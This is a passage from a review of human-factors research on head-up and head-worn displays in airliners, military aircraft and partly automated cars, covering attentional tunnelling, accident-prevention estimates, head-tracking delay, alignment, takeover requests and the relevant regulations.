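The scene-linked readings might have helped only because they added markers to the trail. Shelden and colleagues tested this with 30 more participants in three groups. One group saw dials along the trail with fixed pointers, another saw dials showing the compass heading, which was no use for the task, and the third saw dials showing altitude. Only the altitude dials improved how well people followed the trail. Attending to either the symbols or the scene apparently helped with the other only when the symbols were part of the scene and participants were using them.

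Moving a fixed readout away from what the operator is following is a simpler way to get some of the benefit. Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, gave 32 men the same flying task with a fixed digital altitude reading in one of four places. Participants held their altitude about equally well wherever the digits were, but they followed the trail worse when the digits lay directly over it. This problem disappeared when the digits were about 8 degrees away or more, which is a little less than the width of a fist at arm's length.

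Oddly, people did better when they had to move their eyes. Foyle and colleagues offer one possible explanation, that someone looking at overlapping objects may not realise which one they are attending to, while an eye movement makes it obvious. Overlaying the digits also made performance only slightly worse than showing no reading at all, and the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers justified by citing earlier results.

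These experiments measured how steadily people followed a known trail, not whether they noticed unexpected events. Wickens and Yeh report that scene-linked symbols have generally helped people detect such events too, but have not eliminated the drawback. Mode labels are also awkward to link to the scene. A VNAV ALT sign beside the runway would move with the scene, but the pilot would still have to know what it meant.

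### Accidents a head-up display might have prevented

Simulator results do not show how many crashes head-up displays prevent. Supporters often cite a study by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, which concluded in 2009 that the technology might have prevented 38% of recent accidents. Rockwell Collins, which makes head-up displays, commissioned the study (Flight Safety Foundation, 2010).

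*Safety at Eye Level* (Lacagnina, 2010) describes the method behind the 38% figure. Two of the foundation's fellows, Robert Vandel and Earl Weener, selected 983 accidents from 1995 to 2007 involving larger turbine-powered aircraft. For each accident, they assumed that the pilot flying had a working head-up display and that both pilots were thoroughly trained to use it, then rated whether the display might have prevented the accident: highly likely, likely, unlikely, highly unlikely or impossible to tell. The 38% combines the "highly likely" and "likely" cases.

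| Type of accident | Accidents | Might have been preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff and landing | 341 | 237 (69%) |
| Loss of control | 123 | 70 (57%) |
| Landing gear and related problems | 207 | 5 (2%) |
| All types, including others | 983 | 374 (38%) |

This pattern makes sense because a flight path vector can help a pilot who is about to land short, but not one whose landing gear has failed. The study attributed much of the benefit to the flight path vector, the energy cue and the airspeed error symbol, which would have been the most useful symbols on Asiana 214.

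The percentages themselves deserve less trust. One safety professional rated the cases subjectively, and another audited every tenth one. The rater knew how each flight had ended, and so knew which symbol the pilot should have been watching. Such hindsight can mislead. In Johnson and Pritchett's simulator experiment, four pilots hit the ground although a flight path vector was showing them the steep descent. A reviewer who did not know the pilots had the symbol could easily have concluded that it would have saved them.

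The foundation also looked only at accidents that had happened, and judged only whether a head-up display would have helped. Its method cannot count new accidents that the display might cause, for example when a pilot fails to notice an aircraft on the runway. Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents without the displays. If the displays prevent 38 but cause 10 others, the real reduction is 28, but this method would still give 38. Payload Asia's *Head up displays could cut accidents* (2010) mentions American Airlines research that found a possible link between head-up displays and poor touchdowns, the sort of effect the foundation's study could not detect.

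A comparison of accidents per million flights for aircraft with and without head-up displays would be stronger evidence. It would reflect both the accidents the displays prevented and any they caused, as used by real crews, including those who are tired or badly trained. But accidents are rare, and airlines that buy head-up displays may also have newer aircraft and better training, so researchers would have to match the two groups carefully.

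The foundation was more cautious about an earlier study, which covered accidents from 1959 to 1989 and arrived at 31%. *Head-up Guidance System Technology (HGST)* (1991) calls its conclusions "reasonable estimates based upon a subjective analysis". The 2010 announcement gave 69% as the likelihood of preventing a takeoff or landing accident in an aircraft with the display, but the ratings show only that a reviewer thought the display might have helped in 69% of such accidents.

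### When the autopilot is flying

Most of these experiments tested people flying by hand. One of the most consistent benefits of a head-up display is a more accurate flight path, but this helps little when the autopilot is already following the path. Zheng and colleagues found no significant reduction in workload from the display when the automation did most of the work.

One early experiment did include the autopilot. In *Head-up transition behavior of pilots with and without head-up display*, eight Boeing 727 pilots each flew 31 approaches, some by hand and some on autopilot. (The numbers match those in the runway experiment, so these were probably the same pilots.) Without the display, pilots generally did not look outside until they were below the cloud. With it, all but one stayed head-up from then on. Pilots took over from the autopilot quickly and smoothly with or without the display.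 But these were routine takeovers for landing, so the result is weak evidence about how pilots take over when the automation has done something strange.

The other experiments give some indirect evidence about mode changes. Wickens and Yeh report that pilots noticed changes on the display better when it was head-up, which suggests that moving the mode labels there would help. In the figures from Hooey and colleagues, pilots with a head-up display missed no more panel events than pilots without one, which is mildly reassuring if the labels stay on the panel, but both groups missed about half. Hooey and colleagues also left out events that pilots had to diagnose from several clues, as they often must with a wrong mode.

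It is also unclear whether someone watching an autopilot tunnels more or less than someone flying by hand. McCann and colleagues thought that active control would concentrate a pilot's attention on the symbols, so a pilot who is only monitoring might look around more freely. But pilots are worst at noticing what they don't expect, and automation that almost never fails gives them little reason to expect a problem.

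Hooey and colleagues suggest that when one pilot uses a head-up display, the other should look outside. That would help the crew notice an aircraft on the runway, but it conflicts with the usual practice of having the other pilot watch the panel, which shows much of the information about the automation. The two pilots would have to divide their attention among the display's symbols, the view outside and the panel.

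Putting the mode labels about 8 degrees from the touchdown zone might ease the problem, since it would keep them clear of the runway and still spare the pilot a head movement. This suggestion combines results from different tasks, though, and people in the NASA experiment needed the altitude digits all the time, whereas pilots need a mode label only occasionally.

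## How head-mounted displays differ

A head-mounted display moves its symbols with the wearer's head, while a head-up display stays straight ahead. For example, as an airliner turns towards the runway on autopilot, a pilot looking 25 degrees to the right of the nose to find the runway could easily miss a mode change on a head-up display. A head-mounted display's optics also focus the symbols at a distance, but a computer has to track where the wearer is facing and redraw the symbols to match.

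NASA's Langley Research Center tested see-through display glasses for airline use. *Flight Test of a Head-Worn Display as an Equivalent-HUD for Terminal Operations*, by Shelton, Arthur and colleagues, describes how the head tracker works. Inertial sensors on the glasses follow the head's movements, but their readings drift. A small infrared camera, also on the glasses, corrects the drift by finding reflective stickers at known places in the cockpit. The tracker gives the head's angle relative to the aircraft, and the aircraft's own instruments give the aircraft's heading.

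The computer can then place an outside object by subtraction. From left to right, the sum is

position on the display = bearing of the object − heading of the aircraft − angle of the head from the nose

If an aircraft's heading is 80 degrees and the pilot's head is turned 25 degrees to the right, the pilot is facing 105 degrees. A runway at a bearing of 110 degrees is 5 degrees to the right of that, so the computer draws the runway's outline 5 degrees right of the display's centre. If the pilot turns their head another 10 degrees to the right, the outline moves to 5 degrees left of centre and stays over the real runway.

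### Fixed to the head, the aircraft or the world

An airspeed readout doesn't correspond to any location in the outside world, so the designer has to decide what it should stay fixed relative to. This choice hardly matters on a head-up display, because the glass moves with the aircraft. On a head-mounted display, the designer has three options.

| The symbol is fixed to | What happens when the pilot looks 25 degrees to the right | What it suits |
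|---|---|---|
| The head | It stays in the same part of the pilot's view | Mode labels, airspeed and altitude, if the pilot needs them everywhere |
| The aircraft | It stays straight ahead, outside the view of NASA's 35-degree-wide glasses | A marker for the nose, or labels that should have a permanent place in the cockpit |
| The world | It stays over the same object or direction outside | The horizon, flight path vector, runway outline and other aircraft |

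Fixing a symbol to the wrong frame of reference can produce a convincing but false picture. If the flight path vector were fixed to the head, for example, it would appear over whatever the pilot looked at, so a pilot glancing at a hangar would see a symbol indicating that the aircraft was flying into it.

When the nose rises 10 degrees, a pilot looking forward sees the horizon drop, while a pilot looking directly out of the side window sees it tilt by 10 degrees. If a head-mounted display still drew the forward-view horizon when the pilot looked to the side, the drawn line would drop but stay level, so it would not match the real horizon behind it.

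It is harder to decide where to put mode labels. Arthur, Shelton and colleagues (2017) compared two arrangements in *Evaluation of a Head-Worn Display System as an Equivalent Head-Up Display*. The "virtual HUD" put every symbol where a real head-up display would show it, so the mode labels disappeared when the pilot looked far enough to the side. The "split" version fixed the mode labels, airspeed and altitude to the glasses but kept the horizon and flight path vector aligned with the outside world.

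Some pilots liked the split version because they could always see the critical information. But the fixed symbols could cover the flight path vector at certain head angles. Pilots also thought the vector jittered more in the split version, although the computer drew it identically in both. The motionless symbols beside it apparently made its movement more obvious.

Fixing the labels to the head lets a pilot who is supervising an autopilot see a change wherever they are looking. It also makes the labels hard to keep clear of the runway. NASA's earlier work on fixed digits suggested a gap of about 8 degrees, but a label that follows the head can drift across the touchdown zone whenever the pilot glances aside. A designer could keep the labels fixed to the aircraft and bring a label into the pilot's view for a few seconds when it changes, though neither NASA test included this design.

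### Delay

The tracker, computer and display all take time, so the picture always matches where the head was facing a moment ago. For symbols fixed to the aircraft or the world, the resulting error is roughly

misplacement = head turning rate × delay

When the head turns at 100 degrees a second, a delay of 50 milliseconds shifts a symbol anchored to the outside world by 5 degrees (100 × 0.05) in the direction of the turn. The symbol slides back into place when the head stops. A label fixed to the head doesn't shift this way because its position on the display stays the same.

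Engineers can use the same formula to measure the delay. NASA mounted its glasses on a rig that swung them back and forth at a known rate, measured the angle between the picture and the real scene, and divided it by the rate. The average delay was 86 milliseconds. When the head turns at 100 degrees a second, that delay causes an error of 8.6 degrees, a quarter of the width of the display.

The FAA lets a head-up display misplace a symbol by up to 0.29 degrees at the centre of the display. With the delay in NASA's glasses, even a slow head turn of just over 3 degrees a second would cause a larger error. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, the head could turn at about 14 degrees a second before the error exceeded the limit. The FAA wrote this limit for displays that don't move, so a head-mounted display may not need to meet it during a quick glance, but it does need to while the pilot is judging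 whether the aircraft will reach the runway.

Experts disagree about how much delay is acceptable. Arthur and colleagues cite one guideline for helmet displays under which 50 milliseconds is preferred, 100 is marginal and 150 is unacceptable. They also cite tests suggesting that the delay should be under 20 milliseconds. Pilots in their own study said they felt compelled to keep their heads as still as possible on the approach, which defeats much of the purpose of wearing the display.

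Turbulence makes the problem worse because it shakes the pilot's head without warning. It also complicates the tracking, because inertial sensors on the head respond to the aircraft's motion even when the pilot's head stays still in the cockpit. The computer has to subtract that motion. A software error in NASA's simulator experiment left out this step, but the researchers think the error had little effect because the simulated approaches were straight and had no wind or turbulence.

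### Alignment

Poor alignment causes error even when the head is still, but delay does not. An installer aligns a head-up display with the aircraft once, and it should stay aligned. Glasses sit slightly differently each time someone puts them on, and they can slip.

In NASA's flight test, the pilot pressed a button to bring up an alignment pattern, lined it up with a small holographic sight above the instrument panel, and pressed the button again. Most pilots found this easy, but some had trouble finding the sight or holding the pattern steady in turbulence.

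Suppose the glasses then slip enough to lower every symbol by 1 degree. On a 3-degree approach at 1,000 feet, the flight path vector would mark a spot about 4,800 feet short of where the aircraft is heading. A pilot watching the autopilot fly a good approach could conclude that the aircraft was about to land short, and take over unnecessarily. A drawn runway outline would help the pilot notice the error, because it would slip by the same amount as the vector. If the outline no longer lies on the real runway, the display is probably wrong rather than the autopilot.

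That check is useless in cloud. Arthur and colleagues say that a head-worn equivalent of a head-up display would have to show the crew whether its alignment and head tracker could be trusted. The version they flew showed a green dot when head tracking was normal. The dot is a small addition, but the supervisor now has to monitor the head tracker as well as the other automated systems.

### Field of view, weight and fatigue

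A head-mounted display can show symbols in any direction, but only a limited number of them at once. NASA's glasses had a field of view 35 degrees wide and 20 degrees high, compared with 46 by 34.5 degrees for the head-up display in its simulator. In the flight test, several pilots had to tip their heads or the glasses down to see the scale showing whether they were left or right of the approach path.

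In a strong crosswind, the runway and the flight path vector may be off to the side of a head-up display's glass. A pilot wearing a head-mounted display can turn towards them. But in one of NASA's flights, a large crosswind put the runway behind the altitude symbols, which were part of the virtual head-up display and so stayed fixed relative to the aircraft.

The glasses and tracker weighed about 200 grams (7 ounces). A head-up display weighs far more (14 kilograms in NASA's simulator), but the aircraft carries it. The pilots needed a tight strap to hold the glasses steady, and the strap pressed the glasses into their noses and ears. Shelton and colleagues concluded that even 7 ounces might be too heavy to wear for more than an hour. This is a serious limitation for supervising automation, since a pilot may have to watch an autopilot for many hours.

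In *Operational and Human Factors Considerations for Synthetic Vision Systems and Head-worn Displays*, a report for the FAA, Fercho, Watson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 70 people familiar with the technology and found similar concerns. Respondents worried about fit, about displays shifting over time or being jolted in a hard landing, and about getting an oxygen mask on over the display.

### One eye or both

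A monocular display shows an image to one eye. A biocular display shows the same image to both eyes, and a binocular display shows each eye an image drawn for that eye's viewpoint. Monocular displays are lighter and leave the other eye with a natural view. Biocular and binocular displays avoid giving the eyes conflicting images, but they need more equipment, and the optics for the two eyes must be aligned with each other.

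Pilots of the Apache, an attack helicopter that the US Army introduced in the mid-1980s, wear a display over one eye. An infrared camera on the helicopter's nose turns with the pilot's head, and the display shows the camera's picture overlaid with flight symbols. The pilot can look around and see the ground at night, while the uncovered eye sees the cockpit or the darkness outside.

The brain can't easily merge two very different pictures, one from each eye. One may fade from awareness for a while, or the two may alternate, an effect called binocular rivalry. A pilot could therefore miss a mode label that is lit, in focus and in front of one eye, because the pilot is aware only of what the other eye sees.

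The camera's position causes a second problem, because the pilot sees the world from somewhere other than their own head. The simulated camera in NASA's experiment was about 5 feet below the pilot's eyes and 6.5 feet in front of them. This shifted the picture by only 0.14 degrees for an object 2,000 feet away, but the shift would be about 3 degrees for an object 100 feet away. Helicopters hovering among trees are often that close to objects, which airliners on approach rarely are.

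### The F-35 helmet

According to Fercho and colleagues, the F-35 fighter is the first combat aircraft in about 50 years without a head-up display. Its helmet, which costs about $400,000, projects flight information and night-camera video in front of both eyes. A fault in the picture can therefore affect everything the pilot sees outside, whereas an Apache pilot always has one eye free of the display.

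Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Heads Up* reports that Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's chief operational tester, told a Senate committee that the early helmets had jittering symbols, delay and problems with night vision. Engineers reduced the jitter by adding tiny inertial sensors and software that cancelled out the shaking. An assessment in AIN (2014), an aviation news outlet, called this "the 95-percent solution". Flight tests in 2013 also found the delay in video from the cameras around the aircraft acceptable. When the manufacturers delivered the first third-generation helmet, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it had a better night camera and automated alignment.

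The third-generation helmet still had a problem called green glow. In very low light, stray light from the display made the information hard to read, according to Janes (2020). Pilots landing on an aircraft carrier at night have to pick out dim lights on a dark sea, and even a faint glow can hide them. The US military restricted some night carrier landings because of the problem (The Japan Times, 2019).

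The F-35 programme solved this by replacing the helmet's liquid-crystal displays with organic light-emitting diode (OLED) displays, a redesign it finished in 2019. A liquid-crystal display blocks light from a lamp behind it, but some light gets through even where the picture should be black. In an OLED display, each dot makes its own light and can switch off completely. The new displays had a projected life of only four years, which the Pentagon wanted to extend to save money.

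In *F-35 'Green Glow' Can Impact Night Ops, USAF Investigation Shows*, Everstine reports that the Navy and Marine Corps began retrofitting the new version, but the Air Force did not, even though its own investigators called for changes. The Marine Corps Times' *F-35 helmets that fix 'green glow' are on their way* quotes an official as saying that the military was still pursuing either an improved third-generation helmet or a fourth-generation one.

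### NASA's tests for airliners

Many airliners lack the space above the pilot's head for a head-up display's projector, so NASA wanted to know whether a pair of glasses could do the same job. Arthur and colleagues tested 12 airline crews in a moving simulator, where each captain flew two approaches with a real head-up display, two with the virtual one and two with the split version. The captains steered by hand, with the autothrottle on, and could see about 1,000 feet along the runway. All three displays used the same green symbols.

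The captains followed the approach path about equally well with each display. All 72 landings were within the acceptable area of the runway, and 88% were in the smaller area the researchers considered desirable. The captains' ratings of workload and situation awareness also did not differ significantly between the displays.

The speed at which the aircraft hit the runway was less reassuring.

| | Landings | Descending faster than 6 feet a second at touchdown | Faster than 10 feet a second |
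|---|---|---|---|
| Head-up display | 24 | 5 | 0 |
| Glasses, virtual HUD | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| Glasses, split version | 24 | 11 | 2 |

With the glasses, 44% of landings were harder than desired, compared with 21% with the head-up display. The difference in average touchdown speed narrowly missed statistical significance, and one crew made the four hardest landings. But an experiment this small can easily miss a real difference, so this is not good evidence that the displays are equivalent. The captains complained that the glasses cut off their side vision, and the glasses also had a smaller field of view than the head-up display. Either might have caused the harder landings.

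NASA also surprised the crews twice, by ordering them to abandon a landing at 100 feet and by failing an engine during takeoff. The crews coped about as well with the glasses as with the head-up display. The automation did nothing unexpected in either case, so the experiment does not show whether pilots would catch a wrong mode. Fercho and colleagues found ten experiments that put computer-drawn terrain on a head-mounted display, covering approaches, taxiing, hovering and recovery from unusual attitudes, but the tasks they list do not include detecting a wrong autopilot mode either.

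NASA then tried the glasses in a King Air, a small twin-engined aircraft, with seven experienced test pilots. The pilots stayed close to the approach path, but in turbulence the delay produced what Shelton and colleagues call a "jittery, bouncy" display. Pilots reported eye strain and some headaches. When a clip-on screen blocked the outside view to imitate cloud, they reported little or no eye strain, even in turbulence. This suggests the strain came largely from seeing the symbols move out of line with the real world.

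The display was also too dim for daylight, so the pilots wore clip-on sunglasses over it. They still liked being able to look around. When air traffic control told them about another aircraft, they could turn towards it and see a blue diamond marking its position. They could also keep the runway's extended centreline in view throughout the final turn.

On average, the pilots gave the glasses 3.7 out of 5 for equivalence to a head-up display, and rated them better for situation awareness. But the King Air had no head-up display, so they were comparing the glasses with head-up displays they remembered from other aircraft. Being able to look around helps a pilot find traffic, but it is unclear whether it also helps a pilot keep track of the autopilot.

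### What regulators allow

The FAA circular *Electronic Flight Displays* does not cover pilots' head-mounted displays, and the draft of Change 1 does not alter that. The circular does not ban them, but a manufacturer cannot get one approved just by following it. US rules for enhanced vision, which uses a sensor's picture to show pilots the runway through fog, allow the picture on a head-up display "or an equivalent display". SAE published guidance for head-worn displays in 2023.

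The European regulator, EASA, certified the SkyLens, made by Universal Avionics, for the ATR 42 and 72 regional airliners. AIN (2020) called it the first head-worn display certified for civil aviation. The FAA followed in 2023, approving a system with two SkyLens displays, one for each pilot, on the Boeing 737-600 to 737-900. In 2024 it found the system suitable for enhanced-vision operations. Universal Avionics said in its approval announcement that the system halves the minimum visibility pilots need (ASDNews, *Universal Avionics Receives FAA Approval for ClearVision under AerAware*, 2023).

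At least two airlines outside the United States, Aurigny in the Channel Islands and Drukair in Bhutan, use the displays on their ATRs. Aurigny says it has landed in poor visibility when it would otherwise have had to divert. These airlines value the displays mainly for helping pilots see the runway rather than for monitoring the automation.

The rules for helicopters are less settled. EASA's *Installation of a Head Mounted Display on a CS 29 rotorcraft* (2022) proposed special conditions for a one-eye display on a large helicopter, because EASA's existing standards did not adequately cover one. The FAA had already added a rule on transparent displays to its own standards for such helicopters. EASA would treat the display as a primary flight display while the pilot was using it. The pilot would have to be able to switch off its imagery without letting go of the controls. Attitude symbols would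 have to match the outside view wherever the pilot's head was pointing, which would rule out a horizon fixed to the head.

The accompanying guidance says that both pilots should always be able to see which mode the head-mounted display is in. It does not specifically mention the autopilot's mode, which the FAA expects on a head-up display used to monitor an autopilot. The guidance does refer designers to Europe's general advice on electronic displays, and it calls for enough information that the pilot need not keep looking down. Still, a designer who read it closely could produce a display that always shows its own mode but leaves the autopilot's mode on the panel.

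## Head-up displays in cars that hand control back

General Motors sold the first car with a head-up display in 1988, and by 2022 about 30 brands offered one, according to *Head-Up Displays* (Korentsides, StClair and colleagues, 2022). These displays usually show speed, directions and warnings to a driver who is steering. In a car that drives itself part of the time, the driver may have been looking at a phone for ten minutes when the automation reaches its limits. The display then has to help a driver who knows little about the surrounding traffic take control within seconds.

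### When the driver may look away

The standards body SAE defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road continuously and step in when something goes wrong, with or without a warning. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver may look away until it issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. *Guiding Driver Responses During Manual Takeovers from Automated Vehicles* (Greatbatch, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of roadworks that hide the lane markings. A Level 3 system can keep driving for a while by using a digital map or following the car in front, but it must request a takeover if the markings don't reappear.

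A Level 2 driver is on the loop, like a pilot watching an autopilot, while a Level 3 driver is out of the loop by design. A driver who mistakes one level for the other makes a mode error. If a car drops from Level 3 to Level 2 when rain starts, it still steers and keeps its distance, so its behaviour doesn't show that the driver must now watch the road. A driver who misses the change may keep reading. The HOLD mode on Asiana 214 caused a similar problem, because it changed the pilot's job without changing much that he could see.

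Researchers disagree about which level of automation is in use, and car owners are unlikely to find the levels any easier to tell apart. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, put current cars at Level 2, while Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring (2025), in *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting*, wrote that most current autonomous vehicles operate at Level 3.

### From the request to control

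Suppose a car is driving itself at 90 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway when a broken-down vehicle blocks the way. The system requests a takeover 175 metres from the vehicle, 7 seconds before the car would hit it. In that time, the driver has to notice the request, look up, work out what is wrong and which lanes are free, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and then act.

Researchers usually measure the time from the takeover request to the driver's first action. Shi, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of various in-vehicle human–machine interfaces on drivers’ takeover performance*, counted a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. In the experiments by Gomaa and colleagues, drivers pressed a button on the steering wheel. Drivers can do any of these things before they understand the scene. These actions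 typically take two or three seconds, whereas Shleibik and colleagues cite research suggesting that the whole transition can take 30 to 40 seconds.

Drivers with more time available generally took longer to take over but performed better, according to a 2019 meta-analysis that Liang (2025) describes. Gomaa and colleagues count 129 studies in it. The drivers may have used the extra time to look around. A designer who judged displays by takeover time alone could choose one that makes people grab the wheel too soon.

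Gomaa and colleagues found another sign of incomplete awareness when they gave 37 drivers in a simulator 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice to take over. After taking over, the drivers directed about 4% of their glances at the mirrors, compared with more than 7% when they drove the whole way by hand. Longer notice made no significant difference. The result is only suggestive, because the difference between the two kinds of driving was not significant in a separate analysis of the individual mirrors.

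### What a windscreen can show

A head-up display cannot alert a driver who is looking down at a phone, so sound or vibration usually has to come first. Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which vibration worked better than visual signals for takeover requests during visually demanding tasks. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology in which the request was three beeps and the words "Please Take Over!" in a corner of the windscreen.

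Once the driver looks up, the display can help with the later stages of taking back control. An augmented-reality head-up display draws conformal symbols over the road, such as an outline around another car.

| What the display shows | Example | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the automation is on | A steering-wheel symbol that changes colour | Before the request, it shows whether the driver must watch the road. Afterwards, it confirms who is driving |
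| What the automation has detected | An outline around a stopped car | It directs the driver's gaze to the hazard and helps with understanding |
| The planned path | A line curving into the next lane | It helps the driver predict the car's next move and decide whether to intervene |
| The automation's confidence | A bar that shrinks as the lane markings fade | It gives the driver a reason to look up before a request becomes necessary |
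| The reason for the request | "Lane blocked ahead" | It speeds up understanding and narrows the decision |

The first four are particularly useful at Level 2, where the driver should already be looking ahead. For example, if the display outlines every car except the one braking in front, the driver can see that the automation may have missed it. But the driver would have to notice a missing symbol, which pilots often fail to do. A confidence bar may not warn the driver either, because it can stay high if the system doesn't detect that it has missed something.

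Shleibik and colleagues propose using a camera to find where the driver is looking, then displaying a series of symbols across the windscreen to lead the driver's gaze to the hazard. The symbols would also guide the driver's gaze past other relevant objects, such as a car in the next lane. This could help when the system has detected an object but cannot identify it, since the driver could look and judge. The proposal is meant both to return the driver's gaze to the road and to help the driver understand the situation, but the researchers have not yet built a working prototype or tested it on drivers.

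A display can also keep the driver involved before any takeover request. Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Task-Based AR-HUD in Autonomous Driving*, designed one that suggests manoeuvres, such as a lane change, which the driver can accept and carry out, or decline. This addresses the passivity that Endsley and Kiris blamed for the out-of-the-loop problem. Twenty people watched driving videos with this display and two simpler ones. They found it the most engaging but the least comfortable to look at. Their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control, did not differ significantly between the displays, although the abstract states that this display significantly increased it. The paper's title also mentions "takeover performance", but the paper reports no measurements of a takeover.

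More graphics also give the driver more to interpret. *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display and its impact on driver distraction*, a review of work from 2020 to mid-2025, identifies difficulty understanding the graphics as a recurring problem.

### Windscreen or dashboard

Three simulator experiments compared takeover requests on a head-up display with requests shown lower down in the car. Gomaa and colleagues put the lower requests on a tablet 30 centimetres to the right of the steering wheel, and the other two teams put them on the instrument panel.

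| | Gomaa and colleagues | Greatbatch and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 29, average age 27 | 21, average age 34 | 30, average age 21 |
| What they were doing | Typing or searching on a tablet | Counting letters on the centre console | Playing Tetris on a phone |
| Hazard | Crashes, roadworks and other obstructions | Cones, a box or a stopped vehicle | A broken-down vehicle |
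| Time before collision | 7 seconds | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Response time with the head-up display | 2.59 seconds | 1.60 or 1.74 seconds, depending on the design | 2.67 seconds |
| Response time with the lower display | 2.78 seconds | 2.03 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| Manoeuvre with the head-up display | Closer to the ideal path | More time to spare before a collision | No significant difference |

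In the experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, drivers missed 3 of 116 requests on the head-up display and 15 of 116 on the tablet. The difference in response time became significant only when the researchers counted each missed request as a 7-second response, which widened the gap to 0.62 seconds. The head-up display therefore helped mainly by getting drivers to notice the requests. Most of the misses came from the 15 drivers who spent more time looking at their own task and less at the road. The paper doesn't mention a sound with these requests, and a beep might have prevented many of the misses.

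The head-up display shortened responses on slow city roads but made no significant difference on faster country roads, and drivers rated their overall workload about the same with both displays. Gomaa and colleagues recommend a head-down display for hazardous events in simple surroundings, even though every event in their experiment was hazardous and drivers responded faster with the head-up display in the surroundings they classed as simpler.

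Greatbatch and colleagues tested two head-up designs in a virtual-reality headset. One coloured the lanes green or red to show which were safe, and the other showed the surrounding cars from above. The coloured lanes shortened the average response by 0.42 seconds, during which a car at 55 mph travels about 34 feet. But the dashboard used for comparison showed only a letter A that changed colour, so the improvement might have come from the added information about other lanes, from its position on the windscreen, or from both.

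The researchers also measured awareness with SAGAT, asking drivers after each takeover about their lane, the objects around them and what the alert meant. Although the drivers reacted faster, their awareness scores did not differ significantly between displays, at 83% with the coloured lanes, 81% with the view from above and 79% with the dashboard icon. The display did not significantly affect whether they took the correct action either. Across all the displays, they took the wrong action in about one drive in six. Other cars started in the same positions every time, so drivers could learn where to expect them, which might have hidden a real difference in awareness.

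Shi and colleagues compared the two positions more cleanly by showing identical symbols on the windscreen and the instrument panel, with the same beeps. Response times were practically the same. Eye tracking showed that in the 7 seconds after the request, drivers using the head-up display looked at the request for about 0.5 seconds and at the broken-down vehicle for 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.3 and 1.5 seconds with the instrument panel. The symbol on the windscreen seems to have drawn attention away from the hazard, a mild case of attentional tunnelling.

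Strips of coloured light around the driver's view produced the fastest responses, averaging 2.45 seconds. Drivers could see the strips out of the corner of their eye and hardly looked at them directly. A designer who only wants to get the driver's attention may not need a head-up display.

Shi and colleagues also compared a plain request with one that showed which lanes were safe. The lane information led to gentler manoeuvres, with a peak acceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared instead of 5.7. But drivers who had it looked at their mirrors only 6.5% of the time, compared with 12.4% for those without it. Trusting the display saved effort and worked well because the display in the study was always right. If a car's sensors missed a motorcycle, a driver who trusted the display instead of checking the mirrors could crash.

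None of the three experiments gave drivers both Level 2 and Level 3 automation, so none could test whether a head-up display stops people from confusing the two. Aviation research has a similar gap on whether these displays prevent errors involving the wrong autopilot mode.

### Why drivers are not pilots

Researchers have long been wary of assuming that head-up displays that work in cockpits will also work in cars. Ward and Parkes (1994), in *Head-up displays and their automotive application*, reviewed mainly aviation research and urged careful thought before putting the displays in cars. Their concerns included tunnelling and the complexity of the scene behind the symbols.

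Korentsides and colleagues point out that pilots train rigorously on their displays, while a driver may get only a dealer's explanation or the owner's manual. Most pilots also have regular medical checks that include eyesight. Drivers vary far more in age, vision and experience, and some have cataracts, which scatter light inside the eye and make symbols harder to read.

Car displays also focus much closer than aircraft displays, with Korentsides and colleagues giving a typical distance of 2 to 2.5 metres. Older drivers may struggle to refocus between the symbols and the road. The short distance also makes it harder to keep a symbol over a real object. If a symbol appears 2.5 metres away and the driver's head moves 5 centimetres sideways, the symbol shifts by almost a metre against the road 50 metres ahead, unless the system tracks the head and corrects for the movement.

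The drivers in these experiments were also alone and had 5 or 7 seconds, whereas a pilot watching an automatic landing from 1,000 feet has about 80 seconds until touchdown and usually a colleague to help. Roads also have more kinds of hazard, so a symbol that holds the driver's attention for an extra half-second could be more dangerous. Korentsides and colleagues cite a study in which drivers using a head-up speed display were slower to respond when the car in front braked.

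The benefit of looking down less probably transfers to ordinary drivers, as does the risk of tunnelling, but the size of either effect is much less certain. The experiments tested mostly young adults, and Greatbatch and colleagues excluded anyone who wore glasses. Participants also practised beforehand and then faced between 8 and 30 takeovers in a single session, whereas a real driver might go weeks without one. Pilots in simulators were far more likely to miss an outside event when it was their first surprise, and the same may well be true of drivers.

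### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, requires a dedicated visual signal to show that the system is active. Part of the signal must be easy to see near the driver's line of sight to the road, but a prominent sign on the instrument panel or steering-wheel rim is enough, so a head-up display is optional. A takeover request must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration. Within 4 seconds, the request must become more insistent and include vibration. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to minimise risk, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. By that standard, the 5 or 7 seconds in the experiments are emergencies rather than ordinary handovers.

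On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, due to take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They include a new regulation, UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A late amendment to the draft refers to gaze directed at the area relevant to the driving task (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A camera can check where a driver is looking but not whether the driver understands the scene.

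Draft guidance on the new rules, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let some systems hand control to the driver when someone such as a police officer is directing traffic. If the request to take over gave no reason, the driver could end up searching the road for an obstacle instead of watching the officer.

China helped to write a parallel global technical regulation and is preparing more detailed national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 cars. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the national standards will strengthen requirements for user training and information, to help prevent misuse. Unlike a takeover request, training could teach drivers what they have to do in each mode before they are seconds from a collision.

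## Supervising several aircraft or robots at once

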